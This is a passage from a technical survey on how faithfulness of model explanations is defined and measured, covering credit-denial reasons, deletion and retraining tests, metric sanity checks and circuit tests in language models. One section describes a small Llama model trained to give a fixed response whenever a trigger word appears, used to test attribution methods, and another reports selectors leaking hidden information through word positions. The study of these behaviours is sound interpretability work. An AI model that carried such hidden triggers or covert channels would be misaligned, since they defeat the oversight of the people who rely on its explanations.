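Faithfulness metrics could disagree for three reasons. People may have competing ideas of what faithfulness is, as they do with fairness. They may agree on the idea but define it precisely in different ways, just as "close to the station" can refer to walking distance or straight-line distance. Or the metrics may all estimate the same quantity with different errors.

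Shanklin and colleagues argue for the second account, that faithfulness is one requirement that its general definition specifies incompletely. Their argument runs as follows:

1. All eight metrics judge an explanation against the same kind of fact, which is the model's score at the input and at the comparison inputs. They therefore share a standard of accuracy, which counts against a contested concept.
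2. The metrics differ in the claim they test, the inputs they test it on and how they combine the results. These are differences in the content and scope of a claim.
3. The rewritten metrics reproduce the original rankings exactly, so the differences lie in the quantities themselves. This counts against measurement error.
4. Accuracy requires a definite claim, but an attribution or rationale does not come with one. A reader could take {a} to mean that the prediction depends on "superb" or that "superb" is enough to support it.

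The argument against measurement error is convincing for individual explanations. In the film review, both metrics are calculated exactly and still disagree.

Results averaged over many inputs are less clear. *DocXEval* (2026) compares 13 explanation methods on eight datasets of documents such as forms and receipts. The rankings from sufficiency, faithfulness correlation and area over the perturbation curve were strongly correlated, although these metrics come from three different groups. This is roughly what the measurement-error account predicts. But different quantities can also correlate, as height and weight do, and the study used the same feature groups and reference inputs throughout, which removes one source of disagreement. Infidelity correlated with none of the other faithfulness metrics, but it gave almost all the methods nearly identical scores, so the lack of correlation is poor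 evidence that it measures something distinct.

*Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* found weaker agreement between metrics. Its metric turns explanations into a predictor and tests it on new data. Across 1,040 combinations of dataset, model and data split, the metric's average rank correlation was 0.45 with faithfulness correlation and 0.43 with infidelity. Average rankings of methods may therefore agree somewhat across metrics, but an auditor can't rely on that agreement to judge a single explanation.

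The case against calling faithfulness a contested concept is weaker. The framework includes only metrics that use the model's scores to evaluate explanations, which partly explains the shared standard in step 1. DeYoung and colleagues use another standard for models in which a selector picks words from a text and a predictor receives only those words. They regard the selected words as "inherently faithful" because the predictor had no other input, and they report no faithfulness scores for these models.

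*Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) shows how the two standards can conflict. In its invented example, a film reviewer finds the history of Iran interesting and is disappointed only that the film is so short. The selector has learned to associate "Iran" with negative reviews, so it chooses a negative label, but it passes only "disappointed" to the predictor. Changing "Iran" to "Hawaii" would reverse the prediction. The explanation "disappointed" is therefore faithful by construction but omits "Iran", the word that decided the outcome.

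They also tested whether selectors could pass on hidden information. They trained a separate classifier to guess the models' decisions from the positions of the selected words, without seeing the words themselves. For one model on film reviews, the classifier was right 69% of the time, against 50% by chance. This information was therefore available to the predictor, though the result does not prove that the predictor used it.

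Shanklin and colleagues could reply that the rationale supports a true claim, that the predictor read only "disappointed", and a false one, that the model's decision depended only on that word. Jacovi and Goldberg similarly call the requirement of faithfulness "vague and incomplete" and list eight claims that someone could read into highlighted text, including that it supports the decision, is sufficient for it, and contains all the information behind it. But someone who insists that faithfulness concerns internal computation would not accept changes in the output as the test, however precise the claim. The argument therefore holds for the eight metrics but does not settle what faithfulness means in general, and Shanklin and colleagues limit their conclusion in a similar way.

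Step 4 also needs a qualification because some explanations have an exact meaning. A correctly calculated Shapley value, for example, is an average contribution by definition. The difficulty arises when someone uses the value for another purpose, such as deciding what to tell a rejected applicant.

Jacovi and Goldberg would complete the requirement differently from Shanklin and colleagues. Jacovi and Goldberg start from what people will assume about an explanation and design the system so that the assumption is true. In their proposal, the model first makes a prediction from the full text. A selector then picks words, and the system checks that these words alone lead to the same prediction. This check amounts to a pass-or-fail version of sufficiency. In the film example, with a cut-off of 0.5 for a positive label, {a} would pass with 0.6 and {c} would fail with 0.3. Shanklin and colleagues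 instead ask what would justify a specification in a given setting. They consider what the explanation is meant to explain, which rules govern it and what purpose it serves.

### Limits of the framework

The framework covers attributions and rationales for single predictions. It requires a score for which higher values mean more support for the output. It also assumes that the model stays fixed, which excludes tests that remove features and then retrain the model. Researchers must choose the comparisons without querying the model further, so a search for the input on which an explanation fails worst would not qualify.

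Shanklin and colleagues chose eight prominent metrics that differed from one another, so these are not a representative sample. They think a similar analysis may work for counterfactual explanations but do not carry it out. They also leave open whether some choices, such as the reference input, are part of the specification or a source of measurement error.

### Reasons for refusing credit

American credit law shows what it takes to justify a specification. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, a lender that refuses an application must give the applicant the principal reasons or say that the applicant can request them. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official interpretation requires the reasons to "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". Shanklin and colleagues read this as requiring faithfulness.

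The interpretation sets no fixed number of reasons but advises that more than four are unlikely to help. A lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so stating "length of residence" is enough.

The duty still applies despite recent changes in the law. The CFPB stated in 2022 that the duty applied in full to decisions by complex algorithms, then withdrew that guidance in 2025 along with much other guidance. A rule in force since July 2026 ends liability for policies that are discriminatory in effect but not in intent, according to the law firm Cooley's summary, *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026). Shanklin and colleagues note that the rule kept the notice requirement and the ban on intentional discrimination.

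Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*, propose a way to choose the reasons. The authors worked at the bank Wells Fargo, which later applied for a patent on the method. Their model predicts an applicant's probability of default, and the lender refuses anyone above a threshold. The method compares the refused applicant with an approved reference applicant and divides the difference in their scores among the factors. With two factors, the contribution of factor 1 is

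E₁ = ½ [ s(x₁, x₂) − s(r₁, x₂) ] + ½ [ s(x₁, r₂) − s(r₁, r₂) ],

where x₁ and x₂ are the refused applicant's values, r₁ and r₂ are the reference applicant's, and s is the log-odds of default, which rises with the probability. This is factor 1's Shapley value with the approved applicant as the reference input. Baseline Shapley is the same calculation for any number of factors. The factors with the largest contributions become the stated reasons.

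In the paper's demonstration, which uses simulated data, one applicant has a 29.4% predicted risk of default, above the 25% threshold. The length of the applicant's credit history contributes 59.5% of the difference from the reference applicant, and recent credit inquiries contribute 31.2%.

Related factors can push others off a short list of reasons. For another refused applicant, the two largest contributions come from the number of accounts at least 30 days late and the amount past due, which both describe missed payments. When Nair and colleagues group related factors, missed payments rank first and length of credit history second, so a notice with two reasons would cover both problems.

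#### The reference applicant

The reference applicant in the demonstration has a default risk of only 1.6%. On the log-odds scale, the refused applicant is 3.24 above the reference applicant but only 0.22 above the threshold. About 93% of the difference that the method divides up is therefore the gap between the reference applicant and someone the lender would barely approve.

This can change the reasons. Suppose each missing year of credit history adds 0.2 to the log-odds and each recent inquiry adds 0.5. An applicant with 4 years of history and 3 inquiries is refused.

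| Reference applicant | Contribution of credit history | Contribution of inquiries | First reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very safe: 20 years, no inquiries | 3.2 | 1.5 | Credit history |
| Barely approved: 6 years, 1 inquiry | 0.4 | 1.0 | Inquiries |

Shanklin and colleagues favour a reference close to the threshold because the notice has to explain why the lender refused the applicant instead of approving them, and one of its purposes is to show applicants where they fell short. Shanklin and colleagues also cite an example from the official interpretation that compares the applicant with people at or slightly above the passing score. However, the interpretation's other example uses the average of all applicants, so the law permits a reference near the threshold but doesn't require one. The purpose of the notice is therefore the stronger argument for using one.

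Nair and colleagues' method works with any reference. They discuss using the nearest point on the approval boundary, but warn that the boundary is itself an estimate and that a different reference for each applicant would be hard to explain to customers.

#### Factors that interact

Shanklin and colleagues give an example in which a short credit history and high utilisation (the share of available credit in use) raise the log-odds by 4, but only when they occur together. Missed payments add 3 and inquiries add 2.5, each independently.

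| Factor | Baseline Shapley contribution | Fall in log-odds if only this factor is corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
| High utilisation | 2 | 4 |
| Missed payments | 3 | 3 |
| Inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |

A notice with two reasons would list missed payments and inquiries, but correcting either credit history or utilisation would lower the score more than correcting either listed factor. An applicant who needed the score to fall by 3.5 to qualify could succeed by correcting either omitted factor, but not by correcting only one of the listed ones. If a credit bureau had recorded the utilisation wrongly, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

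Here too, the best pair of factors depends on whether we measure sufficiency or comprehensiveness. Missed payments and inquiries are the best pair for sufficiency, because they account for 5.5 of the total of 9.5 on their own. The best pair for comprehensiveness is missed payments with either credit history or utilisation, because correcting both factors would lower the score by 7, compared with 5.5 for missed payments and inquiries.

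Shanklin and colleagues do not conclude that lenders should rank factors by the effect of correcting each one alone. If the penalty of 4 applied when *either* credit history or utilisation was bad, correcting only one for an applicant with both problems would change nothing, and both would rank last. "Superb" and "wonderful" have the same relationship in the film review. Baseline Shapley would still give each credit factor 2. It has the advantage of dividing a joint effect without counting it twice, but the law requires principal reasons, not shares of a total. Shanklin and colleagues think a lender that uses the method should explain why those shares should determine which reasons applicants see.

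Treating credit history and utilisation as one factor would give the combined factor a contribution of 4 and rank it first, but the lender would still have to decide what to write in the notice. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) makes this point about a group of factors for revolving credit, such as credit cards. A large contribution from the group does not show whether the applicant's problem is high utilisation, a high balance or a low credit limit.

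## Checking whether a faithfulness score measures faithfulness

A specification defines what a faithfulness score should measure, but the score may still respond to something else. Psychologists who design tests call a test valid if it measures what they intended and reliable if it gives consistent results. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues, 2019) applied this distinction to faithfulness metrics for images. A metric that scored every explanation by the brightness of the photograph would be reliable but not valid. An unreliable metric can't be valid, so researchers can rule some metrics out without knowing the correct explanation.

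### The deletion test step by step

Image researchers also call the deletion test pixel flipping. It has five steps:

1. Rank the input's features by their attributions.
2. Replace the top-ranked feature with a value that stands for its absence, such as zero or the dataset's average colour. This value is the fill-in.
3. Run the model on the altered input and record its score for the original class.
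4. Replace the next feature too, record the score again, and continue to the end of the ranking.
5. Plot the scores against the share of features removed and measure the area under the curve.

If x⁽ᵏ⁾ is the input after k of its n features have gone, the area is roughly the average of the recorded scores:

D = [ s(x⁽⁰⁾) + s(x⁽¹⁾) + … + s(x⁽ⁿ⁾) ] / (n + 1).

A small area under the deletion curve is good when the highest-ranked features are removed first, but some studies remove the lowest-ranked features first, and then a large area is good. The direction is easy to confuse. In their example card, Gipiškis and Kurasova warn that a method could game the deletion test to get a high score, but the trick they describe would produce a low one.

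Which ranking scores higher can depend on the value used to replace removed inputs, even for the linear model f = 3a + 2b with inputs a = 1 and b = 2. The gradient (3, 2) ranks a first, and gradient × input (3, 4) ranks b first.

| A removed feature becomes | Scores with a removed first | Area | Scores with b removed first | Area | Better ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 7, 4, 0 | 3.67 | 7, 3, 0 | 3.33 | b first |
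| Its own value minus 1 | 7, 4, 2 | 4.33 | 7, 5, 2 | 4.67 | a first |

*Back to the Baseline* proves a similar result for linear models in general. When removed features are set to zero, gradient × input, Integrated Gradients and two masking methods get the best deletion scores. When features are removed by adding random noise, gradients and SmoothGrad do. A linear model responds in the same way to familiar and unfamiliar inputs, so the results disagree only because the two kinds of removal measure different things.

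### Inputs unlike the training data

Neural networks add a further problem, because a photograph full of grey dots is unlike the images they were trained on. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each test image, and an image classifier's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. New networks trained on images with the same kind of damage reached 63.53%. The remaining 10% of the pixels therefore still held most of the information needed to classify the images, and the original network failed mainly because it had not been trained on such images.

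An attribution method can therefore score well on a deletion test by finding the pixels where a network is fragile. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020) describes a possible case. The curve for Integrated Gradients fell fastest at first and then levelled off, even though the test filled in the deleted pixels from those around them. The review connects this pattern to adversarial examples, which are small changes to an image that make a network fail.

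The insertion test works in the opposite direction, starting with an image made only of fill-in and gradually restoring the original. *Back to the Baseline* compared 11 fill-ins and found that insertion ranked attribution methods much more consistently than deletion did. However, insertion accumulated 80% of its score while the images were still very unfamiliar to the network. Its rankings may be consistent because it favors whichever method makes the images familiar to the network fastest. If so, their consistency would not show that the test measures faithfulness.

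### Retraining after removal

Hooker and colleagues proposed RemOve And Retrain (ROAR) as a remedy. It removes the top-ranked pixels from every training and test image, trains a new network from scratch on the altered images, and measures its accuracy. If the ranking is good, accuracy should drop because the remaining pixels contain little useful information.

"A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks" first tested ROAR on artificial data with 16 features, only four of which carried information about the class. The test deliberately used the worst possible ranking, with those four features last. When features were removed in that order without retraining the model, accuracy fell quickly, so the bad ranking looked good. With retraining, accuracy held until all 12 useless features were gone.

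The full experiment covered 18 attribution methods and three image collections. It required training five networks on each of 540 altered datasets, or 2,700 training runs. Gradients, Integrated Gradients, guided backpropagation (a gradient method that blocks negative signals) and ordinary SmoothGrad did no better than a random ranking. Two variants of SmoothGrad did far better: SmoothGrad-Squared, which squares the noisy gradients before averaging them, and VarGrad, which takes their variance.

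Besides requiring a lot of computation, ROAR scores a method over a whole dataset, so it cannot assess a single explanation. It also tests a different network from the one the method explained. Suppose again that a model computes f = a and that b is always a copy of a. An explanation that names a is correct, but after a is removed, a new model can learn the same task from b. Accuracy does not fall, so the correct explanation scores no better than one that names an irrelevant feature. Hooker and colleagues acknowledged this problem and recommended removing several different fractions of the input, hoping that a sudden drop in accuracy would reveal redundant features.

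In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023, revised 2026), Song, Cha and Seo found that ROAR also favours certain shapes of deleted region. On photographs of birds, a retrained network reached 71% accuracy when a random half of the pixels was deleted, but only 28% when the deleted half was a single random rectangle. Neither choice uses any knowledge of the model. The rectangle lowers accuracy more because scattered deletions leave neighbouring pixels that carry much the same information as the deleted ones.

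Song and colleagues then blurred attribution maps before ranking the pixels. Blurring uses only the map, so it cannot add information about the model, but a Gaussian blur improved the average ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons. Some gains were small. The blur also improved results in 78 of 81 comparisons on ROAD, a variant from *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* that was meant to reduce such distortions.

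Some of these gains could be genuine, since averaging neighbouring values can make a noisy estimate more accurate. The rectangle experiment is stronger evidence of a bias because that objection doesn't apply to it. The bias may also have helped SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad. Hooker and colleagues noticed that these two tended to remove whole objects, while the other methods removed scattered pixels.

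### Realistic fill-ins and symmetric scores

Another remedy is to keep the network unchanged and make the altered images more realistic. *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) uses an image generator to fill in the removed regions. For two classifiers, this separated established attribution methods from random pixel choices more clearly than other metrics did. For a vision transformer, the results were close to those from blurring the regions or filling them with average colours.

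A drawback of realistic fill-ins is that a generator given half of a dog's face may restore the other half, or add something that counts as evidence for another class. *Back to the Baseline* measured this trade-off and found that fill-ins removed less information when they kept images similar to the network's training images. It proposes a different fill-in for each network, using an image that produces no activity in the network's second-to-last layer. This improves the trade-off, but scores for two networks would then be based on different fill-ins.

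In *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024) tried to separate the effect of the removal method from the quality of the ranking. They began with an example of badly conflicting results that includes layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output score back through the network layer by layer.

| Fill-in | Features removed first | Best | Middle | Worst |
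|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patches from random training images | Highest-ranked | Integrated Gradients | LRP | Gradients |
| Patches from random training images | Lowest-ranked | LRP | Gradients | Integrated Gradients |
| Content from an image generator | Highest-ranked | LRP | Gradients | Integrated Gradients |
| Content from an image generator | Lowest-ranked | Integrated Gradients | LRP | Gradients |

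Blücher and colleagues measure the effect of the removal method alone by removing random patches and recording how much confidence the network keeps in its original class. The choice of fill-in affected this score most, with a typical variation of 0.188, compared with 0.074 for the number of patches, 0.055 for the network and 0.037 for the shape of the patches. How realistic a fill-in looked to people was a poor predictor of its effect on a network. Patches of average colour quickly disrupted one network's predictions, while another network with the same architecture but more elaborate training still recognised heavily covered images.

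Blücher and colleagues' second proposal, the symmetric relevance gain, is the area under the curve when the lowest-ranked features are removed first, minus the area when the highest-ranked are removed first. Damage that lowers both curves largely cancels out in the subtraction. They report consistent rankings of attribution methods across 40 removal strategies.

The symmetric score corrects for general damage to the input, but the linear model shows that it still measures something different with each fill-in. With zero as the fill-in, the ranking that puts b first has a gain of 3.67 − 3.33 = 0.33, and the opposite ranking has −0.33. With the other fill-in, the signs switch. *Back to the Baseline* tested the score with more attribution methods and fill-ins and found that its rankings were not entirely stable.

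### Tests of methods and tests of metrics

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) introduced a simple check on explanation methods, based on the idea that an explanation of what a network has learned should change when that learning is gone. They progressively replaced a trained network's weights with random values and compared the explanations before and after. They also retrained networks on randomly shuffled labels. Guided backpropagation failed because its maps stayed much the same, while plain gradients passed.

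Failing this check is strong evidence against a method, but passing it is only weak evidence in its favour, because a method can respond to every change in the weights and still give the wrong answer. For example, a method that swapped the two weights of f = 3a + 2b would pass, even though it would report 2 for a and 3 for b.

Tomsett and colleagues designed comparable checks for metrics. They trained one network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and explained its predictions on 10,000 test images using four attribution methods and an edge detector, which outlines shapes without using the network. One metric was the area over the perturbation curve, with either the highest-ranked or the lowest-ranked pixels removed first. The other was the correlation between each pixel's attribution and the effect of changing that pixel alone. They ran each metric with pixels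 replaced by average colours and with pixels replaced by random colours.

They checked whether a metric ranked the methods in the same order on different images, using Krippendorff's α:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ.

Here Dₒ is the observed disagreement between the rankings and Dₑ is the disagreement expected by chance. A value of 1 means identical rankings on every image, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. Researchers often treat values below 0.65 as unreliable. The highest value in the experiment was 0.48, and it fell to 0.37 without the edge detector, which was easy to rank consistently.

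A metric can have a low α without being noisy. With average colours as the fill-in, repeating the calculation gives exactly the same score, and the low α could reflect real differences, with one method better on frogs and another on ships. But when α is low, a method's average score is a poor guide to its rank on the next image, which matters to anyone who has to rely on the explanation of a single decision.

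Other results bear more directly on validity. Removing the lowest-ranked pixels first reversed the order of the methods and put the edge detector among the best, although the edge detector uses no information about the network. Tomsett and colleagues suggest one reason is that giving every pixel along an edge the average colour changes the edge's contrast but leaves the edge visible. The metrics also agreed poorly with each other. Across the explanation methods, the single-pixel metric's correlations ranged from 0.00 to 0.34 with highest-first removal and from −0.22 to −0.09 with lowest-first removal. Tomsett and colleagues tested only one network and one dataset, and they present the results as proof that metrics can be unreliable, not that they always are.

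*The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics* (Barr, Fatsi and colleagues, 2023) similarly found that, on tabular data, different explanations scored best on different faithfulness metrics.

Hedström, Bommer and colleagues turned such checks into a general procedure called MetaQuantus in *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI* (2023). MetaQuantus makes small changes to the input or the network, which should leave a metric's scores and rankings almost the same, and then disruptive changes, which should alter them. It combines the results into one number between 0 and 1. Researchers can then compare metrics without knowing the correct explanations, but a high number doesn't prove that a metric is valid, because a metric that mostly tracked the network's confidence could also stay steady under small changes and move under disruptive ones.

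### Planted answers

Researchers can test validity more directly on a model they built themselves, because they know how it works. *XAI-Units* (Lee, Wong and colleagues, 2025) uses small networks with hand-set weights, each with one kind of behaviour, much as programmers test one function of a program at a time. It compares each attribution with an expected answer. The table gives the average squared error for four methods, where 0 is perfect.

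| Built-in behaviour | Integrated Gradients | Gradient × input | Sampled Shapley values | KernelSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum of the features | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| One feature cancels another | 0.175 | 0.175 | 0.055 | 0.470 |
| One feature sets another's weight | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.073 | 0.128 |
| A value of zero affects the output | 0.000 | 11.899 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

The tests can expose a specific weakness in gradient × input, which multiplies the gradient by the feature's value and so always gives a score of zero to a feature equal to zero. In a medical model, a heart rate of zero would receive a score of zero for a prediction of death.

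They can also reveal faulty code. One network has features that add the same amount to the raw score of every class and so cannot affect the probabilities. DeepLIFT, which compares a network's activations with those for a reference input, should assign these features zero attribution, but the version in the Captum toolkit had an error of 62.9. Lee and colleagues found that Captum applied a normalisation step to the probabilities, whereas the original method applies it to the raw scores. The error fell to 0 after they corrected this.

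Researchers can test metrics, as well as explanation methods, against known correct explanations. *A comprehensive study on fidelity metrics for XAI* (2024) applies infidelity, faithfulness correlation and two other metrics to a transparent model whose correct explanation is known. If a metric gives that explanation a poor score, the metric is wrong. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023) use artificial data to avoid unnatural inputs. In *FunnyBirds*, they created images of imaginary birds from which they can remove a whole beak or wing. Removing the beak leaves a bird without a beak instead of a bird with a grey patch.

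One of the two main objections to planted answers is that knowing how a model works doesn't always determine the right attribution. In the earlier example of min(x₁, x₂), Shapley values and Integrated Gradients divided the credit differently even though the function was fully known. Lee and colleagues derived their expected answers by setting features to a reference value, usually zero, so an error in their table can mean either that a method failed or that it defines a contribution differently. This is a particular concern for interactions, where Shapley values divide credit that another definition might give to one feature. It matters less for features that cannot affect the output, since most definitions give them no credit.

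The other objection is that success on a built model may not carry over to an ordinary one. Lee and colleagues accept this limitation, and their results from ordinary networks trained on the same data support it. In the test where one feature cancels another, sampled Shapley values had less than a third of the error of Integrated Gradients on the hand-built network (0.055 against 0.175). On the trained networks, the two were about equal (0.068 against 0.060). Lee and colleagues suspect that training spreads the cancellation over many neurons, so fewer gradients fall to zero. However, the trained networks had not learned the task perfectly, so the expected answers were less certain for them.

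A test on language models shows the same difficulty. Lee and colleagues trained two versions of a small Llama model to give a fixed response whenever a trigger word appeared in the prompt, and measured the share of attribution that fell on that word. One version responded to the trigger more reliably but lost more of its other abilities.

| Method | More reliable version | Less reliable version |
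|---|---|---|
| Removing one token at a time | 1.000 | 0.078 |
| Sampled Shapley values | 0.669 | 0.057 |
| LIME | 0.367 | 0.018 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.135 | 0.013 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.040 | −0.006 |

The methods rank in the same order for both versions, which is some evidence that rankings can carry over between similar models. The scores themselves do not carry over, and they do not show whether the methods missed the trigger in the second version or whether that model also relied on other words.

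Tests with planted answers are therefore better at exposing a method's faults than at showing that it is reliable. If a method attributes the output to a feature that cannot affect it, the method has failed on that model, and anyone who relies on it elsewhere needs a reason to think the fault won't recur. A correct answer shows only that the method can handle that behaviour in that form. The tests are more informative when the built models are more like ordinary ones, which is one reason researchers also plant circuits in trained networks and hidden behaviours in language models.

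### Tabular and changing data

Recent work on tabular data shows another way a faithfulness score can mislead. In *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data*, Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues (2026) compared LIME, KernelSHAP and feature ablation on 32 datasets with three types of model. Feature ablation replaces one feature at a time and uses the change in the model's output as the attribution. One of their metrics, faithfulness estimate, also replaces features and checks whether the output changes in line with the attributions.

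Pereira and colleagues grouped the models by predictive performance and averaged each method's scores on this metric within each group. Feature ablation's averages ranged from 0.79 to 0.99, where 1 is perfect, while KernelSHAP's ranged from 0.21 to 0.57. Pereira and colleagues point out that feature ablation and the metric rely on similar logic. If both removed the same features and filled them in the same way, ablation would score 1 for any model.

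They also ran a version of the deletion test, which barely separated the three methods. For correct predictions by models in the 65–70% performance group, the average areas were 0.503 for LIME, 0.512 for KernelSHAP and 0.502 for feature ablation. The first metric had shown a clear winner, so a study that reported only one of the two metrics would have reached a different conclusion depending on which it chose. KernelSHAP and LIME used just 200 samples per explanation, so estimation error may account for part of their lower scores on the first metric.

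Faithfulness scores can also go out of date. Stefanowski notes in his 2026 overview that existing measures assess an explanation at one point in time, while many deployed systems receive data whose patterns shift. For example, if the reference input is an average of recent data, attributions can change as that average drifts, even if the model and the input stay the same. Old averages used to replace deleted features may also become unnatural, which would change deletion scores.

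Stefanowski and a colleague have developed measures for comparing explanations before and after such a shift. Their explanations consist of prototypes, typical examples that represent a model's predictions, and the measures track how far the prototypes move and which cases they represent. In experiments on artificial and real data streams, these measures helped detect when the data had changed. But a faithful explanation should change when the model does, so checking whether the new explanations are as faithful as the old ones would require a separate test. Stefanowski calls for more benchmarks with known answers.

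## Faithfulness of circuits inside language models

Researchers test an attribution by changing a model's input, and they test a circuit by changing signals inside the network. Suppose a prompt reads "After Anna and Tom sat down, Tom passed the salt to". A language model should continue with "Anna". Researchers call this task indirect object identification, or IOI. A claimed IOI circuit lists the attention heads and other components that produce the answer, and the connections between them. The test has three steps:

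1. Run the full model on a prompt and record its probabilities for the next token.
2. Run it again, replacing the signal on every connection outside the circuit. Components in the circuit compute as usual from whatever they now receive.
3. Compare the two sets of probabilities, and average the result over many prompts.

The replacement can be the same connection's signal on another prompt (resampling), its average signal over many prompts (mean ablation), or zero (zero ablation). If the other prompts have the same structure but different names, resampling and mean ablation preserve what all the prompts share, such as the fact that a name comes next, while zero ablation removes that too.

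A common score is the negative Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For each possible next token, one takes the logarithm of the full model's probability divided by the circuit's, and weights it by the full model's probability. The sum over tokens, averaged over prompts and with its sign reversed, is the score:

F(S) = −E[ Σᵧ p_M(y|x) · ln( p_M(y|x) / p_S(y|x) ) ].

Here p_M is the full model's probability of token y after prompt x, p_S is the probability when only circuit S is intact, and E is the average over prompts. The score is 0 for a perfect match and negative for worse matches.

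A circuit whose probabilities are close to the full model's can still give a different top answer. Suppose the full model gives "Anna" 55% and "Tom" 45%. A circuit that gives them 45% and 55% has a different top answer but scores −0.02 on negative KL divergence, where 0 is a perfect match. A circuit that gives them 99% and 1% has the same top answer as the model but scores −1.39.

### Small changes to the test

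Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) warned early about such scores in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*. They identified six choices in a circuit test, including the replacement value, the token positions affected, and whether to replace a component's whole output or only the signal on one connection. Seven earlier studies had used seven different combinations of these choices.

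Miller and colleagues rescored a circuit for indirect object identification (IOI) that another team had found by hand in GPT-2 Small. The score measured how much more strongly the circuit predicted the right name than the wrong one, as a percentage of the same difference in the full model. The original study reported 87%. Replacing signals on single connections instead of whole outputs pushed the median well above 100%, while using resampled values instead of averages as replacements lowered scores. Some combinations gave negative scores, which means the circuit predicted the wrong name more strongly.

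The score also depended on whether averaging across prompts came before or after calculating the percentage. Suppose the full model's preferences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. Averaging the preferences first gives 2.5 ÷ 2.5, or 100%. Calculating a percentage for each prompt first gives 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%. Scores also varied widely between prompts, so a good average could come from large overshoots on some prompts and failures on others.

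The replacement used in an ablation can also determine which circuit is correct. Miller and colleagues studied a tiny transformer, compiled from a known program, that reports what proportion of the characters so far are the letter x. One connection supplies only the positions of the characters, which are the same for every prompt. The circuit needs this connection if the ablation uses zeros, which destroy the positional information, but not if it uses resampling, which leaves the information unchanged. Three automatic discovery methods that used resampling had seemed to miss part of the true circuit, but they recovered it perfectly once Miller and colleagues defined it by resampling too. They conclude that researchers must specify the ablation before they can say which circuit is best.

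### When the better circuit scores worse

A score that depends on the test could still be useful if it ranked circuits correctly. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (*Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, 2026) checked this with pairs of equal-sized circuits. They used four tasks in pretrained language models: IOI, completing a year that must be later than a given one (Greater-Than), completing Python documentation, and predicting acronyms. Ten more tasks came from *InterpBench* (2024), a collection of small transformers trained to implement known circuits.

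They tested how often each circuit gave the same answer as the full model on 100 new prompts, including when the model was wrong. For the Greater-Than task, they counted valid answers instead. They called a pair of circuits misranked if the one with the better faithfulness score did worse on this test.

They first made alternative circuits by swapping components in and out of the published or known ones, without using a discovery method. With resampling, the KL score misranked 4.4–7.8% of pairs of edited circuits on the pretrained models' tasks and 0.7–16.3% on the semi-synthetic ones. On Greater-Than, the rate rose from 4.4% to 53.4% when zeros replaced the resampled signals. Zero ablation wrongly favoured circuits that gave valid answers 25.5 percentage points less often on average. Zeros were not the worst choice on IOI, where the score misranked 19.5% of pairs with zeros and 24.7% with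 averages.

Geng and colleagues then ran four discovery methods 30 times per task. The table shows misranking rates for pairs of circuits from the same method on the pretrained models' tasks.

| Method | How it selects connections | Resampling | Mean | Zero | Average loss with resampling (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | Estimates effects from gradients | 15.9% | 23.1% | 44.1% | 1.82 |
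| EAP-IG | Estimates effects with integrated gradients | 24.4% | 46.2% | 37.6% | 1.10 |
| ACDC | Tests and removes connections in turn | 20.6% | 25.2% | 39.9% | 0.87 |
| Edge-SP | Learns which connections to keep | 13.2% | 18.8% | 42.9% | 1.96 |

Resampling misranked 13.2–24.4% of pairs, but the practical effect was small on average. The last column shows the average loss on the yardstick when a pair was misranked, which is at most two points. Each of the 100 test prompts ran with three different sources of replacement signals, so on a task with one answer per prompt, a loss of one point means a difference of three answers out of 300. Some misrankings could be chance differences between nearly equal circuits, but others are substantial. Among the edited circuits on the pretrained models' tasks, 333 of the 2,879 misrankings with resampling led to a loss of at least five points. Changing the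 score made little difference, as two alternatives to KL misranked 16.4% and 17.6% of discovered pairs, compared with 18.0% for KL.

#### Why the rankings reverse

Geng and colleagues suggest that replacing signals from outside a circuit changes the conditions in which it operates, and that some circuits tolerate this better than others. To test this, they chose 100 misranked pairs whose error persisted on new prompts and caused a loss of at least half a point. They then restored the full model's signals on some connections outside the circuits, without changing the circuits themselves. This corrected the ranking for 96 pairs, on both the original prompts and new ones. For 60 pairs, restoring about 5% of the groups of outside connections was enough.

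The experiment shows that the outside signals can determine the ranking. The search tried up to 50 sets of signals per pair, which gave it many chances to find a reversal, but the check on new prompts limits this problem. Geng and colleagues also acknowledge that restored signals may supply information that a circuit would not compute itself.

#### Is the yardstick fair?

One objection is that the test itself uses resampling. A circuit cannot run without some signal on the missing connections, so Geng and colleagues resampled those signals when they compared its answers with the model's. The jump on Greater-Than therefore shows that zeros and resampling rank circuits differently, but not which ranking is right. Someone who wants a circuit to include the mechanism that recognises that a year comes next has a reason to prefer zeros.

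The objection is weaker when the faithfulness score also uses resampling, but those results have another explanation. The score compares probabilities while the yardstick compares answers, and these comparisons can favour different circuits, as in the example of Anna and Tom. The score and the yardstick also use different prompts.

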